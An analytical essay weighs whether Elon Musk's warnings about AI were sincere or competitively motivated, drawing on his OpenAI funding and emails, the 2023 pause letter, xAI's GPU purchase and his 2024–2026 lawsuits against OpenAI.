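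Musk says he stopped giving to OpenAI because he lost faith in its leaders. His money manager, Jared Birchall, testified that the quarterly payments of $5 million lasted about a year, according to Courthouse News. The last came in May 2017, though Musk kept paying rent until 2020 (*I did say that i would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026)). Musk has testified that he began losing confidence during negotiations over OpenAI's future later in 2017. *How Elon Musk Squeezed OpenAI* says he had halted the payments months before those talks, which would make his explanation doubtful. But if he normally paid every three months, his first missed payment would have been due in August, when the talks began, so the dates don't establish whether he stopped paying before he began losing confidence.

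### The private emails

The lawsuit and OpenAI's public replies to it made public many of the emails Musk exchanged with OpenAI's other founders between 2015 and 2018. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. Musk wrote them privately, so they are better evidence of what he believed than his speeches are. But the two sides in the lawsuit chose which emails to release, so the collection is not a random sample. Even in private, Musk was also writing to people he wanted to motivate.

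In February 2016 Brockman asked Musk how much OpenAI should pay its researchers, and Musk told him to go higher. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote, adding that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This is strong evidence that he was sincere. Musk was OpenAI's main funder, so he was arguing to spend more of his own money, and he gained no publicity from telling Brockman about his stress.

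Two later emails also suggest real concern. In January 2018 Brockman mentioned the "fig leaf" that Musk had noticed in other institutions' work on safety, so Musk had evidently complained in private that this work was for show. In December 2018 Musk wrote that humanity's future was "unfortunately" in the hands of someone whose name is blacked out. By then he had no shares in OpenAI and had been off its board for ten months.

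Most of what Musk wrote, however, was about the competition to build AI. He had helped start OpenAI after Altman suggested in May 2015 that, if AI could not be stopped, someone other than Google should build it first. In his emails, Musk repeatedly brought up Google's lead, and much less often the risk of machines escaping human control. In January 2016 he forwarded a warning that OpenAI's plan to publish its research might make the world less safe. Sutskever replied that OpenAI could share less as it got closer to building powerful AI, and Musk answered "Yup".

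Musk also did not always respect the people working on safety. OpenAI's lawyers confronted him at trial about calling the company's safety team "jackasses", according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*.

The emails are therefore evidence of a narrower concern than the one in his speeches. Musk seems to have been truly afraid of powerful AI under Google's control. That fear was about AI but also about losing to a competitor, and the two would have been hard to separate from the beginning.

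### Tesla and the second premise

Musk's warnings in 2014 and 2015 did nothing for Tesla, although critics can say that he already had an AI business to protect because its cars used AI. A speech about superintelligence could not hurt other carmakers, and the regulation he wanted might have made Tesla's own software harder to sell. His shares in DeepMind cannot explain the worry either, because Hassabis's warning led him to invest.

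The objection is stronger from 2016 onward, because OpenAI had gathered researchers whom Musk's companies needed. He helped recruit one of them, Andrej Karpathy, to Tesla. He also told a Neuralink executive that he had "no problem" with attempts to hire others, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). When OpenAI considered buying the chip company Cerebras in 2017, Sutskever and Brockman worried that Musk would buy it through Tesla instead. Electrek writes that in 2018 and 2019 Musk began telling investors in Tesla that it would be a major AI company.

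So the second premise is sound for the gift to FLI but less so for the later payments to OpenAI, which may have benefited his other companies.

### The 2017 fight over control

In 2017 OpenAI's leaders realized they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and agreed with Musk that they should set up a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) says he then demanded a majority of the shares, the post of chief executive and absolute control. Messages between Brockman and Shivon Zilis, a go-between, describe him as unwilling to accept less than 50 to 60% of the equity. Musk had a company registered for the purpose on 15 September, and later acknowledged this in court, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders*.

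Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted, but on 20 September they emailed Musk their doubts. They wrote that his plan could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people can. They reminded him of his fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and said it would be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator instead. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he had had enough. He told them to start something of their own or carry on as a nonprofit, and said he would not fund them until they committed to stay.

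Early in 2018, Musk backed another approach, proposed by Karpathy, who was by then at Tesla. OpenAI would attach itself to Tesla and use the carmaker as its "cash cow". OpenAI's researchers would speed up Tesla's work on self-driving, and the money from selling more cars would pay for AI research. Musk forwarded the proposal to Sutskever and Brockman, calling it "exactly right" and saying OpenAI could hope to compete with Google only through Tesla. They refused, and he left the board that February. According to Robertson (2026), he told Gabe Newell, an informal adviser to OpenAI, that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as a counterweight to DeepMind and would try to build one through Tesla.

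OpenAI presents all this as proof that Musk cared about control rather than safety. But a person could want control because he is afraid. If he believes that AI may be catastrophic, that somebody will build it anyway and that he has better judgment than the others trying, he should want to be in charge. DeepMind's founders similarly believed that understanding the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world, according to Metz and colleagues. Someone who only wanted money or power would want control too, so Musk's request for it is weak evidence of whether he was afraid. The terms he asked for are more useful evidence.

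Fear of AI can explain why Musk wanted the deciding vote on when to release a dangerous system, but not why he demanded more than half of the equity. He thought his stake should reflect his position as the largest funder, which is an ordinary business reason. OpenAI says he also told its founders that he did not care about equity personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, which has little to do with AI safety either.

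OpenAI itself reports that Musk later turned down several offers of equity in its for-profit arm, which is some evidence that he was not simply after money. But in December 2018 he put the chance that OpenAI would remain relevant beside Google without dramatic changes at "0%. Not 1%." If he meant that, he may have thought the equity was worth little.

Someone who feared that any one person might control AI should have accepted firm limits on his own power. Musk offered some limits. In an email of 13 September, he wrote that his initial control would "change quickly". He expected a quarter of the influence on a 16-member board, and said that if everyone else was against him, "we should probably lose". In his court filing, he says he insisted that any new company support the nonprofit's mission, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*. He testified that he expected his share to fall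 below half "probably within a few years" (Michigan Public's *Elon Musk testifies against OpenAI, seeking Sam Altman's ouster* (2026)).

Altman, however, testified that Musk would not sign a contract to give up control. He said that when the other founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk suggested it might pass to his children. Altman was a defendant and had good reason to make Musk look bad. But in 2017, years before anyone sued, Sutskever and Brockman had privately raised the same fear that Musk would not give up control.

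In 2016 Musk wrote in reply to a journalist that no single company or person should control AI. The dispute suggests that he did not apply this rule to himself. It is much weaker evidence that he did not fear what AI could do, especially in Google's hands. It also fits the idea that motivated reasoning shaped his solution more than it shaped his fear.

Savitt went further at trial, implying that Musk worried more whenever someone else was in control. We can't tell from the early record whether this is true, because Musk never had sole control of a leading AI laboratory in those years.

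### From 2015 to 2023

It is hard to believe that Musk invented his fear to help xAI, because he was writing about it in private seven years before the company existed. People tend to keep beliefs they have held that long, so he was probably still afraid in 2023 and might have called for caution then even without a company of his own.

Musk's sincerity in 2015 does not explain why he gave any particular warning in 2023 or later. By then he owned an AI company that was behind its rivals and could gain if they slowed down. He may also have believed since 2017 that the world would be safer if he ran the leading laboratory himself, in which case he might not distinguish between slowing a competitor and reducing the danger.

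## The 2023 pause letter and the GPU purchase

By March 2023, Musk had feared AI for about a decade. That month he incorporated an AI company, which also gave him a direct reason to want other laboratories to slow down. Within three weeks, his name appeared on a public letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful models. In its counterclaims against him, OpenAI (2025) argued that the effect of such a pause "would have been to stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up".

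### The order of events

- December 2022: A month after ChatGPT's release, Musk cuts off OpenAI's access to Twitter's data, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly bought thousands of GPUs for a Twitter AI project*.
- 27 February 2023: The Information reports that Musk has approached AI researchers about a new laboratory to compete with OpenAI. He is recruiting Igor Babuschkin, who recently left DeepMind, to lead the effort.
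- 9 March: Musk incorporates X.AI Corp. in Nevada.
- 14 March: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 22 March: FLI puts this date on the pause letter.
- 28 and 29 March: The letter becomes public. On the second day Kahn (2023) reports in Fortune that more than 1,100 people have signed, including Musk.
- 11 April: Business Insider reports that Musk recently bought about 10,000 GPUs for an AI project at Twitter.
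- 14 April: Journalists find the record of the Nevada company. BusinessWorld points out that it is older than the letter, and that the Financial Times has reported the same week on Musk's plan for a rival to OpenAI.
- 12 July: Musk announces xAI.
- November: xAI introduces Grok.

Musk incorporated xAI before he signed the letter, though some coverage of the 2026 trial reversed the order. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, The Verge's live report, stated that he signed shortly before incorporating the company. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from Nevada's business portal, gives 9 March as both the filing date and the effective date of the articles of incorporation, 13 days before the date on the letter. Musk also could not have signed the published text before he had the company, because the letter's notes cite OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4,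 which came out with the model on 14 March.

According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*, Musk was the new company's only director, and his money manager, Jared Birchall, was its secretary. Musk therefore knew he had a competitive interest when he signed the pause letter.

How much the public knew is less clear. OpenAI calls the incorporation "clandestine", which is too strong for an entry in a public register, though Musk announced nothing and the press took five weeks to notice. The Information had already reported his recruiting in February, with three sources and an interview in which Babuschkin denied that Musk's aim was a chatbot with fewer safeguards. An attentive reader of the letter could therefore have known on 29 March that Musk wanted to start a rival to OpenAI, but could not easily have known that the company already existed or that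 he was buying chips.

OpenAI adds that a few weeks after the letter, Musk's personal lawyer demanded confidential documents from it without mentioning that Musk was building a competitor. It says Musk got access about two weeks before he criticised OpenAI on CNBC in mid-May. By then newspapers had been writing about X.AI for a fortnight or more, so OpenAI could have known about the competitor even if Musk's lawyer did not mention it.

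### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause of "at least 6 months" in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all the key companies. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly.

The signatories wanted a pause because, they said, laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. They also mentioned propaganda and job losses. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules for the most advanced systems, and outside experts were to check that everyone followed them.

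Tom's Hardware was wrong to describe Musk as having advocated "an industry-wide halt to AI training", because the letter did not ask for a halt to AI development in general. Two days after the letter became public, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the request concerned "a very small pool of actors" able to train the systems it covered. Companies could go on selling their existing models. FLI also suggested deciding which models were too powerful by setting a limit on the computation used in a training run.

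Under the letter's terms, a laboratory that had already reached GPT-4's level would have had to stop work on its next, larger model, while a new company could have hired researchers, bought GPUs and trained models until it reached the same level. A newcomer looking for an advantage should want such terms, and they are the best evidence that the letter suited Musk. They also mean that buying GPUs did not contradict what he had signed, although it fit poorly with what the letter called "stepping back from the dangerous race".

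Other parts of the letter suited him less. It asked for new regulators, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and government tracking of "large pools of computational capability", which would have included a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. These measures would have applied to xAI from its first large model, and some would have lasted long after a six-month pause. A signatory who wanted only to hold back OpenAI would have had reason to prefer a letter without them.

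### Who wrote it and who paid for FLI

Musk did not choose the limit. According to the Future of Life Institute, its staff wrote the letter in consultation with computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign.

Critics of the letter replied that FLI had depended on Musk's money. After his 2015 gift for safety research, FLI received donations from his charity, the Musk Foundation, which the EU's transparency register listed as FLI's main funder in early 2023. An organisation may try to please a major donor without being told to. But the register gave an incomplete picture. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had given FLI cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars, so FLI could have afforded to lose Musk's support by the time it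 wrote the letter.

FLI's account of the drafting answers the charge that Musk wrote the letter for his own ends, but not the broader suspicion that his money influenced what the institute worked on. Its later conduct is better evidence on that question. The German Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), an entry in the parliament's register of lobbyists, lists a single donor, the Lightcone Foundation, as the source of nearly all of the roughly €38.5 million in donations that FLI received in 2025. In September of that year, FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Such a ban would stop xAI as well as OpenAI. FLI therefore called for something stricter than the 2023 pause, with no exemption that would help Musk, in a year when somebody else was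 paying for its work.

### What is known about the GPUs

Several outlets covered the purchase in April 2023, but they were repeating one Business Insider report based on unnamed sources, so their coverage doesn't corroborate it. According to that report, the GPUs were for a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which Twitter would train on its own data. The project was at an early stage and its purpose was uncertain, though the sources mentioned improving search and advertising. One of them thought the purchase showed that Musk was "committed", since Twitter had little other use for so many data-centre GPUs.

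The date of the order is unknown. Twitter had hired Babuschkin and another DeepMind engineer, Manuel Kroiss, earlier in the year, so Musk may well have planned the purchase before he signed the letter, but nobody has reported that he did. Data Center Dynamics noted that it was unclear whether Musk or Twitter was the buyer, and that nobody had named the supplier.

The model of GPU is also unknown. Tom's Hardware guessed that it was Nvidia's H100, then the newest, but called this speculation. The price casts some doubt on that guess. The same article says that single H100s sold for more than $10,000, so 10,000 of them would have cost over $100 million at retail, while Twitter had reportedly spent tens of millions. Twitter either got a large discount, as companies buying thousands of units often do, or bought something cheaper, such as the older A100 that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT.

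Musk's companies shared equipment freely, which weakens a defence he could offer, that these GPUs were for Twitter and Twitter did not compete with OpenAI. *Elon Musk's xAI is buying equipment—and getting a tax break* (Mathews, 2025) uses public records to trace later purchases for a data centre in Atlanta, one of the two places where the 10,000 GPUs might have gone. In 2023 X asked a local development agency for a tax discount on AI equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. xAI joined the talks in 2024, and by the end of that year the two companies had together bought $700 million of equipment for the site. The agency's chairman, Kwanza Hall, recalled xAI saying it would use the centre at least partly to train Grok.

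Mathews could not establish which GPUs ended up in Atlanta, so the records do not prove that xAI used the 10,000. Those GPUs are separate from the 12,000 that Nvidia later diverted from Tesla to X. The records do, however, make Twitter's name on the order a weak defence. The first Grok was a feature of X, so a language model for Twitter could easily also be a competitor to ChatGPT.

### What 10,000 GPUs could do in six months

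If the pause had happened, how far could Musk have got before he reached the limit himself? A rough calculation needs four assumptions: that he had 10,000 A100s, that all of them were running from the first day, that the pause lasted 180 days, and that training used 40% of the chips' top speed. (Real training runs fall well short of the top speed because chips spend time waiting for data.)

Nvidia gives the A100's top speed as 312 teraflop/s, or 312 trillion arithmetic operations a second, in the number format commonly used for training. At 40% of that speed, each chip performs 124.8 trillion operations a second, and 10,000 chips perform 1.248 × 10¹⁸. Over 180 days, or 15,552,000 seconds, that comes to about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

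OpenAI has not published the corresponding figure for GPT-4. The research group Epoch AI estimates it at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI says in its counterclaims that GPT-4 took 67 times as much computing power as GPT-3. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave 3.14 × 10²³ operations for that model, so the ratio also implies about 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. The two figures may not be independent, since OpenAI's lawyers could have taken their ratio from public estimates such as Epoch's.

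The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. It uses a top speed of 989 teraflop/s for the H100.

| GPUs | Share of top speed | Days of training | Total operations | Share of GPT-4's estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 A100s | 40% | 180 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 92% |
| 10,000 A100s | 30% | 180 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 69% |
| 10,000 A100s, arriving halfway through | 40% | 90 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 46% |
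| 10,000 H100s | 40% | 180 | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 293% |

With A100s, Musk could have run every chip for the whole six months without reaching the limit, so the pause would not have restricted him. With H100s, he would have reached it after about two months, and the pause would then have stopped him from training a larger model too. Whether the letter restrained only his rivals therefore depends partly on which chips he bought, which nobody has reported.

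The calculation overstates the strength of Musk's position in March 2023. He had no trained team, and xAI still had only a dozen founders, including him, when he announced it in July. Besides computing power, a good model requires the right data and methods, which OpenAI had spent years developing. Musk could have done the same training without a pause, so a pause would have helped him only by keeping the leaders from advancing while he did it.

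The arithmetic doesn't show that Musk worked this out before he signed. He would hardly have needed to, since anyone building a model from scratch could see that they were far from a limit set at the level of the world's best model.

### How much a pause would have helped xAI

OpenAI exaggerated the pause's effect when it said everyone else would have "caught up". It could have kept selling GPT-4 and ChatGPT during the pause, and improving them without training a more powerful model. Altman said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. If so, a six-month ban on training anything more powerful than GPT-4 would have delayed OpenAI by less than six months, and perhaps hardly at all.

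Musk may not have known this when he signed. An earlier version of the letter claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, and someone who believed that would have expected a pause to hurt OpenAI more. He may therefore have expected to gain more from a pause than he actually would have.

xAI was also in a poor position to use the time. A six-month pause that started on 29 March would have ended on 29 September, more than a month before the first Grok came out. In Gan's model, even a follower only six months behind could not catch up in that time unless it had as much computing power as the leader. X.AI was three weeks old when the letter became public.

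The Future of Life Institute also thought six months was too short for others to catch up, although it was defending its own letter and answering a question about foreign countries. Finally, Musk would have shared any advantage with every other company below GPT-4's level, several of which already had working models and were better placed than he was to overtake OpenAI.

The letter served Musk's competitive interests, since a pause would have helped xAI more than it hurt it. But the help would have been modest unless the pause lasted much longer than six months, which the words "at least" allowed.

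### Musk's explanations

Musk has discussed signing the letter at least three times, first at the VivaTech conference in France on 16 June 2023, after the press had reported on X.AI but before he announced xAI. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*, quotes him as saying he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but wanted to put on record that he thought it should happen. He also repeated his call for strong regulation and warned of a possible catastrophe, but said a good outcome was more likely.

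His expectation was reasonable. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called a pause a collective action problem that March, meaning that no company would stop unless it knew the others would, and supposed that the letter was meant as "a conversation starter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google that spring to warn about AI, thought a pause made no sense because the research would then happen in China. If Musk agreed with them, he could not have been relying on the letter to slow OpenAI.

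Musk's statement that he expected everyone to ignore the letter is a point in his favour, but he made it after the pause had failed to happen, when it was easy to say. It also takes away much of the letter's value as evidence of his sincerity, because he risked very little by signing a request he thought would be ignored.

Musk gave a different kind of answer in a September 2025 deposition for his suit against OpenAI. The transcript became public in February 2026. While discussing the letter, according to Bizz Buzz, he argued that OpenAI had neglected its users' safety in its hurry to make money. He said that "nobody has committed suicide because of Grok", and that people apparently had because of ChatGPT. The lawsuits over such deaths came well after March 2023, so they cannot explain why he signed the letter. His answer was also a poor defence against the charge of attacking a competitor,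 because it compared ChatGPT unfavourably with his own product.

The third occasion was Musk's cross-examination at the trial, where his testimony ended on 30 April 2026 (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, asked why Musk had not disclosed his plans for xAI when he signed the letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories.

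This answer is consistent with what he said in June 2023, since both treat the letter as a statement of opinion that was unlikely to change anything. But it does not address Savitt's question. A non-binding letter can work only by persuading people, and it persuades them partly through its signatories. Readers who saw Musk's name therefore had more reason to know about his company than if the letter had been a contract whose terms applied regardless of who signed it.

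### Whether he signed to slow OpenAI

The small chance of a pause does not rule out a commercial motive, because signing took little effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Musk thought a pause would be worth $1 billion to him and had a 1% chance of happening. If his signature raised that chance to 1.1%, it was worth $1 million to him. A cynic would have signed at those odds, and so would someone who feared AI and valued even a slightly better chance of a pause.

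The letter could also do OpenAI some harm even if it failed. That same week, the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of GPT models, and the Future of Life Institute wrote that the letter had added to the momentum for action. Such publicity could make regulators and customers more wary of the market leader. There is no sign that Musk was involved in the complaint, and he could expect his own products to eventually attract some of the suspicion.

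The other signatories are better evidence for Musk. They included Bengio, Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, none of whom was setting up a rival to OpenAI. According to Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs*, engineers at DeepMind also signed, although their employer was among the companies being asked to stop. Pranksters added some false names before FLI had checked the list, but FLI says the prominent signatures are genuine.

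But some people on the list had a stake in a pause. Kahn's report names Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, and Connor Leahy, the head of a smaller laboratory called Conjecture. Both ran AI companies that had not built anything like GPT-4, so they stood to gain from a pause in much the same way as Musk. Leahy also worked on AI safety, which shows that an outsider can infer little about an owner's reasons from the company's competitive position.

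Over a thousand people without such a stake also signed, which shows that fear of AI was enough to make many people sign, though it does not prove that Musk shared their motives. Musk had been afraid of AI for years, had paid FLI to fund research on the danger, and liked to make his opinions public. He would probably have signed the letter even if he had never thought of founding xAI, which counts against the claim that he gave this warning because of the benefit to himself. This is not certain, because Hinton was also afraid of AI but thought a pause was pointless.

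Musk's silence about X.AI is the most awkward fact for his defenders. He could have told FLI about the company, or mentioned it on Twitter, and let readers judge his signature accordingly. He may have kept quiet because the news would have made the letter look self-serving. He may equally have kept quiet because founders do not usually announce a company while they are still hiring, and OpenAI says that he spent the months before July recruiting researchers. Either way, he was wrong to put his business ahead of candour, but doing so is different from inventing a danger.

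Motivated reasoning could have influenced Musk here without any plan on his part. He received a finished letter that expressed a fear he already had and would not yet have constrained his new company. He didn't need to persuade himself of anything, and he had no reason to look closely at where FLI had drawn the line. His answer would have been far more revealing if FLI had asked every laboratory to stop training, including those that had only just started.

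Musk is not known to have promised that X.AI would train no large models until the safety rules in the letter existed. Such a promise would have been evidence that he wanted the pause for more than competitive gain, because someone who wanted only to gain ground would have refused to give up his best chance to catch up.

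## The lawsuits against OpenAI and other rivals

Signing the pause letter cost Musk almost nothing, and he didn't expect it to change anything. Suing OpenAI was expensive and took more than two years, and a victory could have forced the company to reorganise. His requests to the courts are therefore better evidence than the letter of what he wants to happen to his competitors. They are less direct evidence about his warnings, because his legal claims concerned broken promises and unfair competition rather than the danger of AI.

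### The 2024 complaints and the $97.4 billion bid

Musk first sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court on 29 February 2024, almost a year after he incorporated xAI. He argued that they had broken a founding agreement to develop AGI as a nonprofit and to share the technology with the public. He asked the court to order OpenAI to make its research public. He also asked for a ruling that GPT-4 was already AGI, which would have put it outside Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology.

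Both requests would have helped xAI, which had introduced Grok less than four months earlier and could have learned from GPT-4's methods. Fear of AI does not explain the requests well, because someone who thinks a technology could kill everyone should hesitate to publish instructions for building it. In 2016, Musk had agreed with Sutskever that OpenAI could share less as its systems became more powerful. He could reply that a secret AGI under Microsoft's control would be worse, and xAI did release its first model for anyone to download a few weeks after he sued.

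Musk withdrew this suit in June 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) notes that he took the case to federal court a few months after the first filing. In November he added Microsoft as a defendant and xAI as a plaintiff, and newly alleged that OpenAI had pressed investors not to fund its competitors. From then on, part of the case was openly about xAI's commercial interests.

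Musk also asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company while the case went on. She refused on 4 March 2025 because he had not shown that he was likely to win, but she offered him an early trial on the core of his complaint.

Three weeks before that ruling, on 10 February, Musk led a group of investors, including xAI, that offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Altman refused on X the same day and offered to buy Twitter for a tenth of that amount. OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the bid on 14 February.

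Musk's $97.4 billion bid could hurt OpenAI even if the nonprofit's directors rejected it. OpenAI was planning to free its business from the nonprofit's control, and would have had to pay the nonprofit a fair price for giving up that control. If OpenAI had meant to pay $40 billion, to use a hypothetical figure, the directors could hardly have accepted that after Musk's offer, and matching him would have cost OpenAI another $57.4 billion. The bid could therefore raise a rival's costs, and it would have cost Musk very little unless the directors accepted it.

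The extra money would have gone to the charity, though, where Musk says it belongs. He also told the court that he would withdraw the bid if the board gave up the conversion. OpenAI fairly objected that he was contradicting himself, since he was arguing in the same case that these assets must not pass into private hands. The bid would have put Musk in charge of a leading AI laboratory, seven years after its other founders had refused him control. According to a later court filing, he discussed the financing with Mark Zuckerberg, who did not join. Zuckerberg had called Musk's fears hysterical and was spending heavily on AI himself, which made him an unlikely partner for a bid meant to protect AI safety.

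Musk's offer also looks like a poor deal for the charity in hindsight. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyers valued the nonprofit's stake in the business at roughly $200 billion.

OpenAI filed counterclaims in April 2025, calling Musk's takeover bid a sham and accusing him of unfair competition. According to Teslarati, OpenAI alleges that he sued in "bad faith" to slow it down and benefit xAI. In August the judge declined to dismiss the counterclaims, which means only that they were plausible enough to proceed.

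### What the court decided in May 2026

When the trial began on 27 April 2026, Musk had two main claims left. He alleged breach of charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI's leaders had misused money he gave for a particular charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment, meaning that they had profited unfairly from it. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

In January, Gonzalez Rogers had let the charitable-trust claim go to trial. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that she found the evidence unclear, but noted Musk's claim that he had donated on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI called the suit baseless.

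The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours on 18 May and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it at once and dismissed his claims, including the one against Microsoft. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

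The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced, shows that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit. They did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity. "There's no finding on breach of charitable trust," Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality".

No court has ruled on Musk's motive either. The trial came closest with OpenAI's defence of unclean hands, which lets a court refuse to help a claimant who has behaved badly in the same matter. OpenAI based this defence on Musk's efforts to hire away its employees for a rival AI business. The jurors did not get to this defence because the time limit had already decided the case.

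The time limit for suing was three years, and Musk filed the federal case in August 2024, so the jurors in effect concluded that he knew of the alleged wrong, or should have known, by August 2021. He says he realised only in late 2022, when Microsoft was arranging to invest another $10 billion, that Altman and Brockman had broken their promises. The jurors could have believed him and still found against him, because the limit runs from when a reasonable person would have noticed the alleged wrong.

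The trial also did little to test the warnings themselves. Each side accused the other of not caring enough about AI safety, but Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped them from offering evidence on the subject and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She said that the case was about a charitable trust and that a trial about AI damaging humanity might come another day.

These limits affected Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who had helped FLI with the pause letter and whom Musk's lawyers called as an expert. Russell told the jury about risks such as cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. He also said that safety conflicts with the race to build AGI, in which the first company to succeed might take everything. After OpenAI objected, the judge kept him from presenting his larger fears about human extinction. Under cross-examination, he agreed that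 he had not assessed OpenAI's corporate structure or its specific safety policies. His testimony therefore supported the view that racing to AGI is dangerous, which would apply to xAI too, but it did not support the claim that OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to Musk.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, but it is unclear whether he has done so. The judge suggested that he would struggle on appeal, Fortune (2026) reported. Appeal judges are reluctant to overturn findings of fact, and when someone should have noticed a wrong is largely a question of fact. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a commentary from the University of Western Australia, predicts that the appeal judges will consider only a narrow legal point of this kind. They are therefore unlikely to comment on why he sued, even if he wins. The jurors did not decide OpenAI's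 counterclaims, and their status is also unclear.

### Whether he sued to hurt a competitor

OpenAI said Musk was trying to undercut its growth and bolster xAI, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In support, OpenAI argued that he did not sue when Microsoft first invested in 2019, that he sued only after he had founded xAI, and that he asked for remedies that would have crippled a rival.

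Musk's delay in suing OpenAI is the strongest part of the argument that the lawsuit serves his competitive interests. OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft that year. In September 2020, Musk wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He had the money to sue then and would have been within the time limit.

But the same tweet helps his defence, because he made his central complaint in it more than two years before he had an AI company to benefit from it. His fear of AI also came before he had one. He complained in private too, texting Altman in October 2022 that OpenAI's reported $20 billion valuation was a "bait and switch". ChatGPT came out at the end of November, so Microsoft's lawyer was wrong to suggest at trial that Musk began to object only after it succeeded.

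Musk can also explain why he accepted the 2019 deal but not the 2023 one. Molo compared OpenAI's business to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. A donor might not object to a gift shop. Microsoft had invested $13 billion by the time Musk sued, and its later deal also gave it access to OpenAI's intellectual property. The comparison helps explain Musk's patience in 2019, but it is less useful for explaining why he did nothing in 2020, when he had already concluded that Microsoft was in charge.

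Altman's brief removal from OpenAI could also have prompted Musk to sue, and it was more recent than the founding of xAI. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 for a lack of candour, and he returned within days with Microsoft's help. Musk filed his first complaint about three months later. He says the board had noticed the same deceptive conduct that made him stop funding OpenAI. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had fired Altman, testified about that decision at the trial. Their evidence suggests that Musk was not alone in distrusting Altman, although losing confidence in a chief executive is different from thinking that he has stolen a charity.

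The timing of Musk's lawsuit fits several explanations. He may have sued because he had a company that would gain, because Altman's return convinced him that nobody inside OpenAI could restrain its leaders, or because ChatGPT's success showed him how much he had given away. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) reports that he told the jury he had provided "$38 million of essentially free funding", which OpenAI had used to create a company worth $800 billion. This testimony suggests that he felt cheated, which is a different motive from competition or concern about safety.

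In his lawsuit, Musk sought to remove Altman from OpenAI's board and undo its for-profit structure while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. In January 2026, his expert witness estimated that OpenAI and Microsoft owed between $79 billion and $134 billion in wrongful gains. The upper figure is about 3,500 times what Musk had donated and almost a sixth of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. A payment that large would have left OpenAI with much less to spend on computing power.

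But severe remedies are normal for this kind of claim. If people in charge of a charity have misused its property, courts can remove them and make them give the property back, and here the property had grown enormously. Evidence that Musk turned down a milder outcome that protected the nonprofit would count more heavily against him. OpenAI offered something similar in May 2025, when it announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business after all, but Musk continued the suit. He could reasonably doubt whether that control would mean much, since the nonprofit ended up owning only about a quarter of the company. Still, a person interested only in the charity had less reason to keep suing after the announcement.

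Musk's main reply is that the money was not for him. In April 2026, a few weeks before the trial, he asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, though in January his lawyers had compared him to an early start-up investor entitled to a share of the gains. OpenAI called the new request an "ambush" and said that he was trying to "recast his public narrative about his lawsuit", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026).

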